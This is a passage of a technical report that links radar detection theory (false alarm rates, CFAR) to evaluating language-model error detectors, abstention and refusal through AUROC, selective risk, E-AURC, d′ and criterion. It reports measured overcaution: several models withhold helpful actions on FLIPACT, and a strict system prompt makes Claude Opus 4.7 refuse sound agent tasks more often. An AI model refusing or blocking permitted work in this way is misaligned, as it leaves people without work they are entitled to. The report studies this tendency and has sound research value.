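| False alarm rate | Miss rate | q = 10% | q = 30% | q = 60% |
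|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 97%, 8.2% | 93%, 25.6% | 87%, 54.7% |
| 10% | 41% | 85%, 4.9% | 75%, 16.5% | 61%, 40.8% |
| 30% | 16% | 65%, 2.5% | 54%, 9.2% | 38%, 26.1% |
| 50% | 7% | 46%, 1.5% | 37%, 5.4% | 24%, 16.7% |

With the threshold held at a 10% false alarm rate, raising error prevalence from 30% to 60% raises selective risk from 16% to 41%, while the ROC curve and its AUROC of 0.86 stay the same. To bring the risk back to about 16%, the operator would have to withhold half of the right answers, and coverage would be 24%, compared with 75% at the lower prevalence.

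### Reporting a detector's performance

A selective risk measured on one set of questions applies only to sets with a similar error prevalence. A report on a detector should give the error prevalence, the operating point (the false alarm and miss rates at the chosen threshold) and the whole curve, so that readers can calculate the selective risk at their own prevalence. This calculation works only if right answers and wrong answers each have the same score distribution on the reader's questions as on the original set, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

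Prevalence also distorts the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which researchers often report beside AUROC. Precision is the share of alarms that are real errors. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* notes, a constant score has an AUPRC equal to the error prevalence. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), one detector reached an AUPRC of 77.1% on the output of MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images. This was only slightly above the share of the model's answers that contained hallucinations, 76.5%. The same detector's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

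### Why radar works at very low false alarm rates

Prevalence is far lower in radar than in any of these examples. If ten aircraft are spread over a million cells, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms for at most ten detections. Operators experience false alarms over time rather than per cell. *Some comments on GMTI false alarm rate* (Doerry, 2011) gives the number of false alarms per second as the probability of a false alarm times the number of independent opportunities for one per second. For radars that look for moving vehicles, a typical specification is one false alarm every ten seconds with a detection probability of 0.85. *Radar Principles*, Levanon's lecture course from Tel Aviv University, describes one false alarm an hour as unnoticeable and one a second as unacceptable.

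If a radar tests a million cells a second, one false alarm every ten seconds corresponds to a false-alarm probability of one in ten million per cell, and one an hour to one in 3.6 billion. Under the formula for pure noise, these probabilities require thresholds of 16 and 22 times the average noise power.

The part of the ROC curve where such a radar operates adds almost nothing to the area under it. False alarm rates up to one in a million occupy a millionth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most a millionth to the AUROC. For the fluctuating target described earlier, the detection probability at false alarm rate F is F^(1/(1+S)), where S is the ratio of echo power to noise power. Integrating over F from 0 to 1 gives an AUROC of (1 + S)/(2 + S).

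| Ratio S | AUROC | Detection rate at one false alarm in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.917 | 28% |
| 31.6 | 0.970 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 87% |

A hallucination detector with an AUROC of 0.917 would be excellent, but this radar, with the same AUROC, would miss nearly three-quarters of its targets. The AUROC ranking of the three cases is correct only because their curves belong to one family and never cross.

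Doerry also warns against comparing rates with different denominators. If false alarms are spread evenly, a radar that produces 0.4 a second over a strip 10 km wide produces only 0.04 a second per kilometre of width. That is a lower rate than that of a radar that produces 0.1 a second over a strip 1 km wide, even though the first radar produces more false alarms in total.

A false alarm rate of one in a million is hard to measure for a language model, because an evaluator would need about ten million graded right answers to observe even ten false alarms. The strictest false alarm rate on published curves is usually around 1%. At that rate, a test set with 500 right answers allows only five false alarms, so a few grading mistakes can shift the threshold noticeably.

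### Reasoning and strict false alarm limits

Even at 1%, choosing a detector by the average can select the wrong one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model detects unsafe text and hallucinations better if it writes out its reasoning first. In the hallucination task, the model receives a question, a source text and an answer, and judges whether the source supports the answer. A false positive, which this report calls a false alarm, is a faithful answer flagged as a hallucination or, in the safety task, safe text flagged as unsafe.

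They tested standard models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, three reasoning models and three fine-tuned detectors on nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets. Each model either gave its verdict directly or reasoned first. The score was the probability the model then assigned to the label "Unsafe" or "FAIL". The table shows averages for two of these models: QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with no special training for the task, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned for safety.

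| | QwQ-32B on hallucinations, direct | QwQ-32B, with reasoning | Llama 3 on safety, direct | Llama 3, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.4% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| AUROC | 0.889 | 0.921 | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 51.8% | 39.2% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Detection rate at 3% | 61.6% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| Detection rate at 5% | 65.6% | 69.1% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

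Reasoning raised the accuracy of both detectors but lowered their detection rate at 1% false alarms. Accuracy depends on the default threshold of 0.5, where the fine-tuned Llama with reasoning flagged 15.3% of safe texts. QwQ-32B had a higher AUROC with reasoning, but its two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and at 1% it detected more without reasoning. The fine-tuned Llama had a higher AUROC without reasoning, so choosing by AUROC would have given the better detector at 1%, while choosing by accuracy would not.

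Because the ROC curves cross, the false alarm rate determines whether reasoning leaves a user with fewer wrong answers. Suppose 10% of answers were hallucinations and QwQ-32B's average rates applied. By the conversion formulas, at a 1% false alarm rate, 6.4% of the answers the model gave would be wrong with reasoning and 5.1% without. At a 15% false alarm rate, where the detection rate is 84.8% with reasoning and 77.4% without, 1.9% would be wrong with reasoning and 2.9% without. Reasoning is therefore the better choice for an operator who can accept many needless abstentions.

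Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. They interrupted the model's reasoning after each word or word piece and asked for its verdict. For one harmless request, a video script about making money with AI tools, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. An ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores would not matter by themselves. The loss occurs because some harmless cases receive some of the highest scores, and a 1% limit on false alarms forces the threshold above nearly all harmless cases.

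The effect did not hold on CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, where reasoning raised QwQ-32B's detection rate at 1% false alarms from 26.6% to 70.6%. Even at the default threshold, reasoning produced a false-alarm rate of only 2.4% there. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning gave QwQ-32B a detection rate of 58.0% over all the hallucination data, better than either mode alone. Averaging did not always help with safety. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 detected 33.0% with averaged scores, less than the 36.1% it detected without reasoning.

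Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked even worse. On the safety data at 1% false alarms, QwQ-32B's stated confidence without reasoning detected 10.0% of unsafe texts, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities under the same prompt. On several datasets it detected nothing. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many answers share the same score and the ROC curve has only a few points. If more than 1% of the safe texts share the highest score, the only threshold that meets the limit is one that flags nothing.

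### Summarising the risk-coverage curve with E-AURC

If an operator limits selective risk instead of false alarms, performance depends on the low end of the score range, because a system with a strict risk limit answers only the questions with the lowest scores. If wrong answers are common even among those questions, lowering the threshold further does not help. Phillips and colleagues found such a "risk floor" for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores alone, selective risk did not fall below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding the trained probe's score lowered the floor.

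The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the expected risk if someone picked the coverage at random. For the ten answers above it is 0.189. Even a perfect score would not get zero, because the system has to give wrong answers once coverage exceeds 1 − q. At a coverage c above that point, the perfect score's risk is 1 − (1 − q)/c, and integrating from 1 − q to 1 gives an area of

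q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

Geifman and colleagues subtract this unavoidable part and call the remainder the excess AURC (E-AURC). A value of zero means that every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one. With only ten answers, one should use the exact sum, which gives an AURC of 0.113 for the perfect order and an E-AURC of 0.076.

E-AURC can distinguish between scores that have the same AUROC. The order W R W W R W R R R R also has 20 correctly ordered pairs out of 24, so its AUROC is the same 0.83, but its E-AURC is 0.063. Its lowest wrong answer is fifth from the bottom, while the first order's was fourth. A formula in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) explains the difference. It expresses AURC as a weighted error rate in which each wrong answer has weight −ln u, where u is the share of answers with scores at or below its own. An error at the 1% mark has a weight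 of 4.6, one in the middle 0.69 and one at the top zero.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. In one of their image tests, AURC preferred a system with both lower accuracy and a lower AUROC. The reason was a handful of the other system's 446 errors, all made with high confidence, and the images turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled. Language-model evaluations are exposed to the same problem, since automatic graders often mark right answers wrong. Traub and colleagues propose averaging the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer given, qM, instead of the selective risk. The resulting area is

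(1 − AUROC) × q(1 − q) + q²/2,

so AUROC and prevalence together determine it. It changed the three best of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

E-AURC also depends on prevalence, although Geifman and colleagues introduced it to allow comparisons between problems. The whole of the next table uses the same ROC curve, that of the two normal distributions. The last column divides E-AURC by the difference between the AURC of a random score and that of a perfect score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses this normalisation because AURC depends on the base error rate.

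| Error prevalence | AURC | AURC of a perfect score | E-AURC | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.328 | 0.233 | 0.095 | 0.26 |

A fivefold difference in E-AURC can thus come from prevalence alone. E-AURC is a better summary than AUROC for comparing several scores on the same answers from the same model, if the grades are reliable and the operator intends to answer only the safest questions. It is a poor choice for comparing different models. When there is a fixed limit on false alarms, the detection rate at that limit is more useful than any area under a curve.

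## Measuring sensitivity and criterion in language models

The area under an ROC curve measures a score's performance over many thresholds. When a model chooses whether to abstain, an evaluator gets only one detection rate and one false alarm rate, which give a single point on the ROC plot. If two models have different points, one may be better at recognising its errors, or they may be equally good and one abstains more readily. Psychologists had the same problem when they tested people on faint sounds. Their version of detection theory, called signal detection theory, separates the two explanations by measuring sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), and criterion, written c.

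### Calculating d′ and c

Both numbers use the function z, which converts a rate into a position on the standard normal distribution. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. With H the detection rate and F the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2.

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, d′ is the distance between their means in standard deviations, and c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the means, in the same units. A system with a positive c is reluctant to abstain, and one with a negative c abstains readily. The detector in the example of 1,000 invented questions had H = 70% and F = 10%, so its d′ is 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81 and its c is about 0.38.

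Now suppose that two models each answer 1,000 questions and would get 500 of them wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers withheld | 300 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Right answers withheld | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| Correct decisions | 750 | 750 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Coverage | 65% | 35% |
| Selective risk | 31% | 14% |

A decision is correct if the model gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. Models A and B make correct decisions equally often, and they separate right from wrong answers equally well. But users of model A get nearly twice as many answers as users of model B, and see more than twice the share of wrong answers.

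*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool only when a request warrants it. The two models had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, averaged over requests that warrant a call and requests that don't. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most requests, including many where it should not have. The paper counts calling the tool as a detection. Here we count withholding the call instead, which replaces the hit rate with one minus the false-alarm rate, and the false-alarm rate with one minus the hit rate. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), d′ stays the same and c changes sign, giving a c of −0.76 for Gemma and +0.64 for Phi.

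### Unequal spread and the z-ROC slope

The interpretation of d′ as a distance requires equal spreads. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and those of wrong answers μ₁ and σ₁. As the threshold moves,

z(H) = (σ₀/σ₁) z(F) + (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁.

The z-ROC, which plots z(H) against z(F), is therefore a straight line with slope σ₀/σ₁. A slope above 1 means that the scores of right answers are more spread out than those of wrong answers. Treating right answers as the target gives the reciprocal slope.

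When the slope is not 1, d′ depends on the threshold. For example, if σ₀ = 1, σ₁ = 0.78 and the means are 1.5 apart, the slope is 1.28, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.27 at a false alarm rate of 1%, 1.56 at 10% and 1.92 at 50%. The scores are the same in all three cases, so an evaluator with only one point per model could mistake a lower threshold for greater sensitivity. An evaluator with several points can instead use d_a, which divides the distance between the means by √((σ₀² + σ₁²)/2) and does not change with the threshold.

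### Sensitivity and criterion in agents

In AgentAbstain, the benchmark of paired agent tasks, the target is a flaw that should make the agent stop, and the alarm is abstention. Liu and colleagues calculated d′ and c for all 17 models, using the same sign convention for c as this report.

| Model | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.01 | 1.73 |
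| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.29 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 1.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| GLM-5 | 0.35 | 1.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 | 1.29 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.99 |

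The 95% intervals around d′ are roughly ±0.25, so many neighbours in the table are indistinguishable. But GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differ in d′, so the models vary in how well they detect the flaws, not only in how readily they act. No model has a clearly negative c. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 are close to neutral, and most of the others lean towards acting.

Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, the share of flawed tasks on which the agent correctly stopped fell from 52.5% to 43.0%. d′ hardly changed (1.27 and 1.32), but c rose by 0.27 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.41). V4 Pro therefore recognises flaws about as well as V3.2 but requires stronger evidence of a flaw before it stops. Liu and colleagues think training that rewards action would produce this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from Gemini 3 Flash in sensitivity, with a d′ higher by 0.57. Both completed about 91% of the sound tasks,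 but Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 21 percentage points more of the flawed ones.

### Prompts mostly move the criterion

The easiest way to correct a model's misplaced c is with an instruction. Liu and colleagues added one of two clauses to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The mild clause allowed the agent to ask a question or decline if something was unclear. It lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's c from 0.76 to 0.38 and left d′ at 1.35. The share of task pairs in which the model handled both versions correctly rose from 36.9% to 47.8%.

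The strong clause required the agent to check that the request was unambiguous, consistent and achievable, and to stop if any check failed. With this clause, DeepSeek's c was 0.40, almost the same as with the mild clause, but its d′ was 1.80. Unequal spread can't explain a difference in d′ at the same criterion, so the strong clause seems to have improved the agent's judgment. But Liu and colleagues knew the benchmark's categories of flaw when they wrote the clause, so the gain may not extend to flaws that nobody has listed. Claude Opus 4.7, whose criterion was already neutral, only became too cautious. Its c moved to −0.65 while its d′ barely changed, and the share of sound tasks it completed fell from 76.1% to 56.4%.

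Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on a larger scale with refusals of unsafe requests. The target is an unsafe request and the alarm is a refusal, so c needs no conversion. They ran 13 models with 72 system prompts, which set eight priorities, such as refusing or answering directly, at three levels of detail. The table shows how much of the variation in each measure each factor accounts for after removing the variation explained by the others.

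| Factor | Variation in d′ | Variation in c |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 91% | 94% |
| Priority set by the prompt | 8% | 29% |
| Level of detail | 1% | 19% |

Average c was 0.30 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and it was lower for the refusing-first prompts in all 13 models. Making a prompt more detailed lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. A small model labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 replies from the three proprietary models.

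Gupta and Tanwisuth report a d′ of 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra, 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three include some of the newest models measured this way, but each figure rests on only 28 to 30 requests. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe, so one request changes the detection rate by 12.5 percentage points. The figures are therefore too uncertain to rank the three models. They are also weak evidence of how well a model recognises factual errors, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's d′ is about half as large on flawed agent tasks as on unsafe requests.

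### Temperature changes the answer as well as the score

Sampling temperature seemed to be another way to move c alone. In experiments with people, researchers shift the criterion by changing how much participants are paid for detections and false alarms, without changing what they hear. Temperature likewise doesn't change the logits the model computes for each token. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli therefore predicted, before collecting data, that AUROC would stay within 0.016 while c moved between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials.

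The prediction failed. When the temperature was raised from 0.1 to 2.0, AUROC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 for every combination of model and question set, and accuracy fell. The criterion also moved, from about +2.88 to about +1.40 at the extremes, in the sign convention used here. Cacioli did not give the models the option to abstain in this experiment, so this criterion does not describe a decision they made.

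The analogy with payments fails because temperature changes the answer being judged as well as its score. Some of the errors added at high temperatures are probably easy to detect because they consist of improbable tokens. A higher AUROC therefore does not imply greater knowledge, and a threshold or d′ measured at one temperature does not apply at another.

The size of the rise is less certain than the argument. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the same trials and added a fourth model, Gemma 2 9B. For three of the four models, the amount of information the score carried about correctness barely changed with temperature. The reanalysis also corrected the grades, because the automatic grader had made more errors on some models than on others, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The correction raised Mistral's measured accuracy at a temperature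 of 1.0 from 42.7% to 56.0%. The next table compares the two analyses on one question set at that temperature, with all slopes converted.

| | First analysis | Reanalysis, original grades | Reanalysis, corrected grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, AUROC | 0.773 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Mistral, AUROC | 0.713 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama 3 base, AUROC | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, z-ROC slope | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
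| Mistral, z-ROC slope | 1.75 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 base, z-ROC slope | 1.28 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first analysis sorted the scores into 20 bands of equal width, and the reanalysis used eight bands that each held the same number of answers at a temperature of 1.0. When many answers fall into one wide band, they count as ties, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Higher temperatures spread the scores over more bands, which could raise the measured AUROC even if the ranking of the answers did not improve. This may account for part of the rise.

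If the scores were normally distributed, the choice of bands would hardly affect the slope, but the two analyses disagree even on whether right or wrong answers have the more varied scores in the Llama 3 base model. Cacioli had interpreted the first set of slopes as a sign that models are firmly confident in some correct answers and only weakly confident in others, but there now seems to be little evidence for that. The sensitivities in the reanalysis are more trustworthy. For two normal distributions, AUROC equals the share of a standard normal distribution below d_a/√2. Mistral's corrected d_a of 1.12 implies an AUROC of 0.79, which matches the measured value. The first analysis had given Mistral a d_a of 1.97, which implies an AUROC of 0.92, far above the 0.71 measured in that analysis.

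### A scale of evidence with a fixed zero

On an ordinary benchmark, c depends on the mix of examples, because the midpoint lies between whatever easy and hard cases the benchmark contains. Dong and colleagues wanted criteria that they could compare across models, so they built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 yes-or-no questions with a computed amount of evidence for each. A question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. The state v is a whole number with 0 as normal, and the tool shifts it by an amount m. The benefit is

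ΔU = |v| − |v + m|.

For a very dry room, v is −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings the room to 0, so ΔU is +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes 3 takes it to −5, so ΔU is −3. The right answer is Yes exactly when ΔU is positive. The same two tools also appear with a dangerously wet room, where the answers are reversed, so a model has to consider the room's state as well as the tool.

To keep withholding as the alarm, let e = −ΔU be the evidence against acting. Dong and colleagues fitted a curve that in this form reads

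P(No) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(e − t))).

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion t is the level of evidence at which the fitted probability of answering No is one half. A model with a negative t rejects even some helpful actions.

The 44 open models tested had 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity rose with size within most families, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3 4B to 0.58 for Qwen3 32B. Among the models without a reasoning mode switched on, 21 had a criterion that could be placed within the range of the scale, and t was negative for 18 of them. Size did not determine t, since two releases of Mistral-Small with 24 billion parameters had t = −2.18 and t = +1.10.

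Part of this caution is a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "No" means acting. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still too ready to withhold after this preference was accounted for.

### Moving the criterion inside the model

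Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion directly. They found a direction in a model's internal activations that separated its Yes answers from its No answers, and added a vector along that direction while the model answered. They made the change permanent by training an unsteered copy of the model to imitate the steered one. The table shows results on questions held out from training.

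| Model | a before | a after | t before | t after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | −2.33 | +2.11 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | −1.88 | −0.86 | 65% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | −2.17 | −0.30 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | −3.47 | −0.19 | 59% | 62% |

None of the changes in *a* was statistically significant, but this does not show that sensitivity stayed the same. A further test bounded the change within 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B but was inconclusive for the other two models. The evidence is stronger on other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark, and the AUROC stayed within 0.02 of its old value wherever Dong and colleagues could measure it. Accuracy rose where a model had withheld too much and mostly fell or held steady where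 it had already acted too readily.

Training on the correct answers had a much larger effect. It raised accuracy on FLIPACT by 17 to 24 percentage points and sensitivity (a) by about 0.5 to 1.2, and it also shifted the criterion. However, the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

### Models respond to the sign of the evidence

A stronger echo is easier for a radar to detect, but stronger evidence made almost no difference to the models' answers on FLIPACT. The median model answered Yes for 13–17% of harmful actions, whether they made things slightly or much worse, and for 43–52% of helpful ones. No model answered Yes reliably more often at ΔU = +3 than at ΔU = +1. Models also answered Yes for 40% of the actions that overshot slightly and left the state no better.

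A simple step between harmful and other actions predicts the answers about as well as the fitted curve. In nine of the 21 models, the share of Yes answers never reached one half at any level of evidence, so for those models t is extrapolated from the fitted curve rather than observed. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the sign and rank of the criterion. The questions convey the size of a problem only through words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", so the models' evidence may still be graded on other tasks. For FLIPACT, d′ and c calculated from helpful and harmful actions alone are easier to defend than a position on a seven-point scale.

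The criterion is also less fixed than FLIPACT's stable values suggest. Across 18 models, sensitivity on FLIPACT correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks, but the correlation between the criteria on FLIPACT and When2Call was close to zero. Phi-3.5-mini withheld too readily on FLIPACT but called tools too readily on When2Call.

### Why meta-d′ does not fit free-form answers

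A model that performs a task badly may have little information to base its confidence on. Its right and wrong answers then get similar confidence even if it uses that information perfectly. Psychologists correct for this in two-choice tasks with meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the task to produce the recorded confidence ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to the actual d′ is 1 when the confidence ratings reflect all the available information.

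*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it was spoken or written, and whether it was missing a "the". Every ratio was between 0.5 and 1. When the prompt attached a high risk to one of the two responses, all three models shifted their criterion in the appropriate direction.

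Meta-d′ requires a choice between two responses, which a question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't offer. Cacioli used meta-d′ on free-form answers in an earlier version of the reanalysis but withdrew it. Using correctness in place of the two responses makes d′ and meta-d′ depend on the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. The resulting ratios followed the z-ROC slopes almost perfectly.

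The objection does not affect d′ for abstention, where the system either answers or abstains and the answer is either right or wrong. But differences in d′ between models may partly reflect how well they know the subject. Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the score removes, I(correct; score)/H(correct), where I is mutual information and H is entropy. For the 1,000 invented questions, knowing whether the alarm sounded removes 30% of the uncertainty. For the real models, the scores removed between 15% (Gemma 2) and 30% (Llama 3 base). This measure gave the same ranking as AUROC, but there were only four models and their entropies were similar.

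### Choosing between a new threshold and a better score

With equal spreads, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is exp(d′ × c). The Bayes rule sets that ratio equal to k, the constant determined by the costs and the error prevalence, so the best criterion is

c = ln(k)/d′.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. For models A and B, which get half the questions wrong, k is 1/3 and the best c is −0.72. Model A currently loses an average of 0.15 points per question, and model B gains 0.15. At the best criterion, both would gain 0.16. A new threshold would therefore improve model A's result by 0.31 points but barely change model B's. To improve model B, its operator needs a better score, and raising d′ to 2.5 would bring the result to 0.33.

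This diagnosis requires graded questions from the intended use, because a criterion measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the 95% margin around model A's d′ is about ±0.4, and with 500 of each it is about ±0.2. The margin around c is half as wide. A test set may therefore be large enough to show that a threshold is badly placed but too small to show that one score is better than another.

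In one case in Cacioli's data, only a better score would help. Every model's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers least well in science and technology. In a separate test, Cacioli had each model compute the probability of the listed correct answers. In most cases, the listed answers scored no better than the model's own wrong answers (d_a was about 0), although they were easy to tell apart from randomly chosen wrong answers (d_a between 1.7 and 3.4). Token probability depends both on how natural the wording is to the model and on whether the answer is right, and moving the threshold cannot separate the two.

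## How radar keeps its false alarm rate constant

Like an abstention criterion, a radar threshold may stop working when conditions change. CFAR detection is designed to avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each range gate based on the power in the surrounding gates.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

Suppose that noise power follows an exponential distribution, as receiver noise does, and an engineer wants a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The formula for a single cell puts the threshold at 9.21 times the average noise power. If the average later changes and the threshold does not, Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* gives the new rate as

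actual rate = (intended rate)^(assumed noise power / actual noise power).

Doubling the noise power halves the exponent, which raises the false alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Quadrupling it raises the rate to 1 in 10. For a radar that tests a million cells a second, false alarms would rise from 100 a second to 10,000 and then 100,000. If the noise power halves instead, the rate falls to 1 in 100 million, but the threshold is then needlessly high, so the radar misses weak targets.

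Stricter false alarm rates are even more sensitive to changes in noise. *An Investigation of CFAR Techniques for Airborne Radars* (Vrckovnik and Faubert, 1990) cites a calculation by Finn and Johnson in which a 3 dB increase in noise raised the rate from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Decibels (dB) measure power ratios on a logarithmic scale, where 3 dB is a doubling and 10 dB is a factor of ten.

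Before CFAR, operators adjusted the threshold by hand as conditions changed. TU Berlin's *CFAR Detection* credits Howard Finn and R. S. Johnson with the first cell-averaging version, which they published in 1968.

### Cell averaging step by step

The detector repeats the same procedure for every range gate:

1. It reads the power Y in one gate, the cell under test.
2. It skips a few guard cells on either side.
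3. It reads the power in N reference cells beyond the guard cells, usually half on each side.
4. It averages these N values to get a noise estimate Z.
5. It multiplies Z by a fixed number a, and raises an alarm if Y is at least aZ.

Guard cells are needed because a target's echo usually spills into the neighbouring gates. Without them, a strong target would raise its own noise estimate and could go undetected. According to TU Berlin, Finn and Johnson's original design had no explicit guard cells, and engineers added them in the 1970s. A typical car radar today has 16 reference cells and two to four guard cells.

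With a multiplier of 12.45, a noise estimate of 2 units gives a threshold of 24.9, so an echo of 30 triggers an alarm. If rain increases the estimate to 20 units, the threshold rises to 249 and the same echo no longer triggers an alarm.

Many radars sort echoes by speed as well as distance, measuring speed from the Doppler shift in the echo's frequency. Vrckovnik and Faubert take reference cells from both neighbouring speeds and neighbouring distances.

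### Deriving the false alarm rate

Let μ be the unknown average noise power. If the noise estimate is Z, the exponential formula gives a false alarm probability of e^(−aZ/μ). The overall rate is the average of this probability over all the values Z could take.

Since Z is the sum of the reference powers X₁ to X_N divided by N, the exponential splits into a product of N factors, e^(−(a/N)Xᵢ/μ). The reference cells are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. Each Xᵢ/μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1, for which the average of e^(−sX) is 1/(1 + s). Therefore

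false alarm rate = (1 + a/N)^(−N).

The false alarm rate does not depend on the noise power μ. Solving for the multiplier gives a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1), where P is the intended false alarm rate. For N = 16 reference cells and a rate of 1 in 10,000, a is 12.45, compared with 9.21 if the noise power were known.

(Purdue University multiplies the sum of the reference cells instead of their mean, which makes the multiplier 16 times smaller, or 0.78. TU Berlin defines the estimate as a mean but prints the formula for a sum. Applying 0.78 to a mean would raise a false alarm in 47% of empty cells.)

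The false alarm rate doesn't depend on the noise power because the detector is scale-invariant. If the power doubles in the cell under test and in every cell of the window, the noise estimate and the threshold double too, so the decision stays the same. Weinberg (2017) states in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* that, for exponential noise, any estimate that scales with its inputs gives a constant false alarm rate. The mean, the median and the largest value all scale this way, although each needs its own multiplier.

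### The price in detection

The higher multiplier allows for errors in the noise estimate, which occasionally comes out too low. It also costs some detections. For a fluctuating target whose average echo is S times the noise power, the cell under test has mean μ(1 + S), and the derivation above gives

detection rate = (1 + a/(N(1 + S)))^(−N).

If the noise level is known and the false alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the radar detects half of such targets when S is 12.3. If the radar has to estimate the noise level from 16 reference cells, S must be 16.6, so the echo must be 35% (1.3 dB) stronger. Engineers call this difference the CFAR loss, and using more reference cells reduces it.

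| Reference cells | Multiplier | Extra echo power needed | CFAR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.30 | 86% | 2.7 dB |
| 16 | 12.45 | 35% | 1.3 dB |
| 32 | 10.67 | 16% | 0.6 dB |
| 64 | 9.91 | 8% | 0.3 dB |
| Noise power known | 9.21 | 0% | 0 dB |

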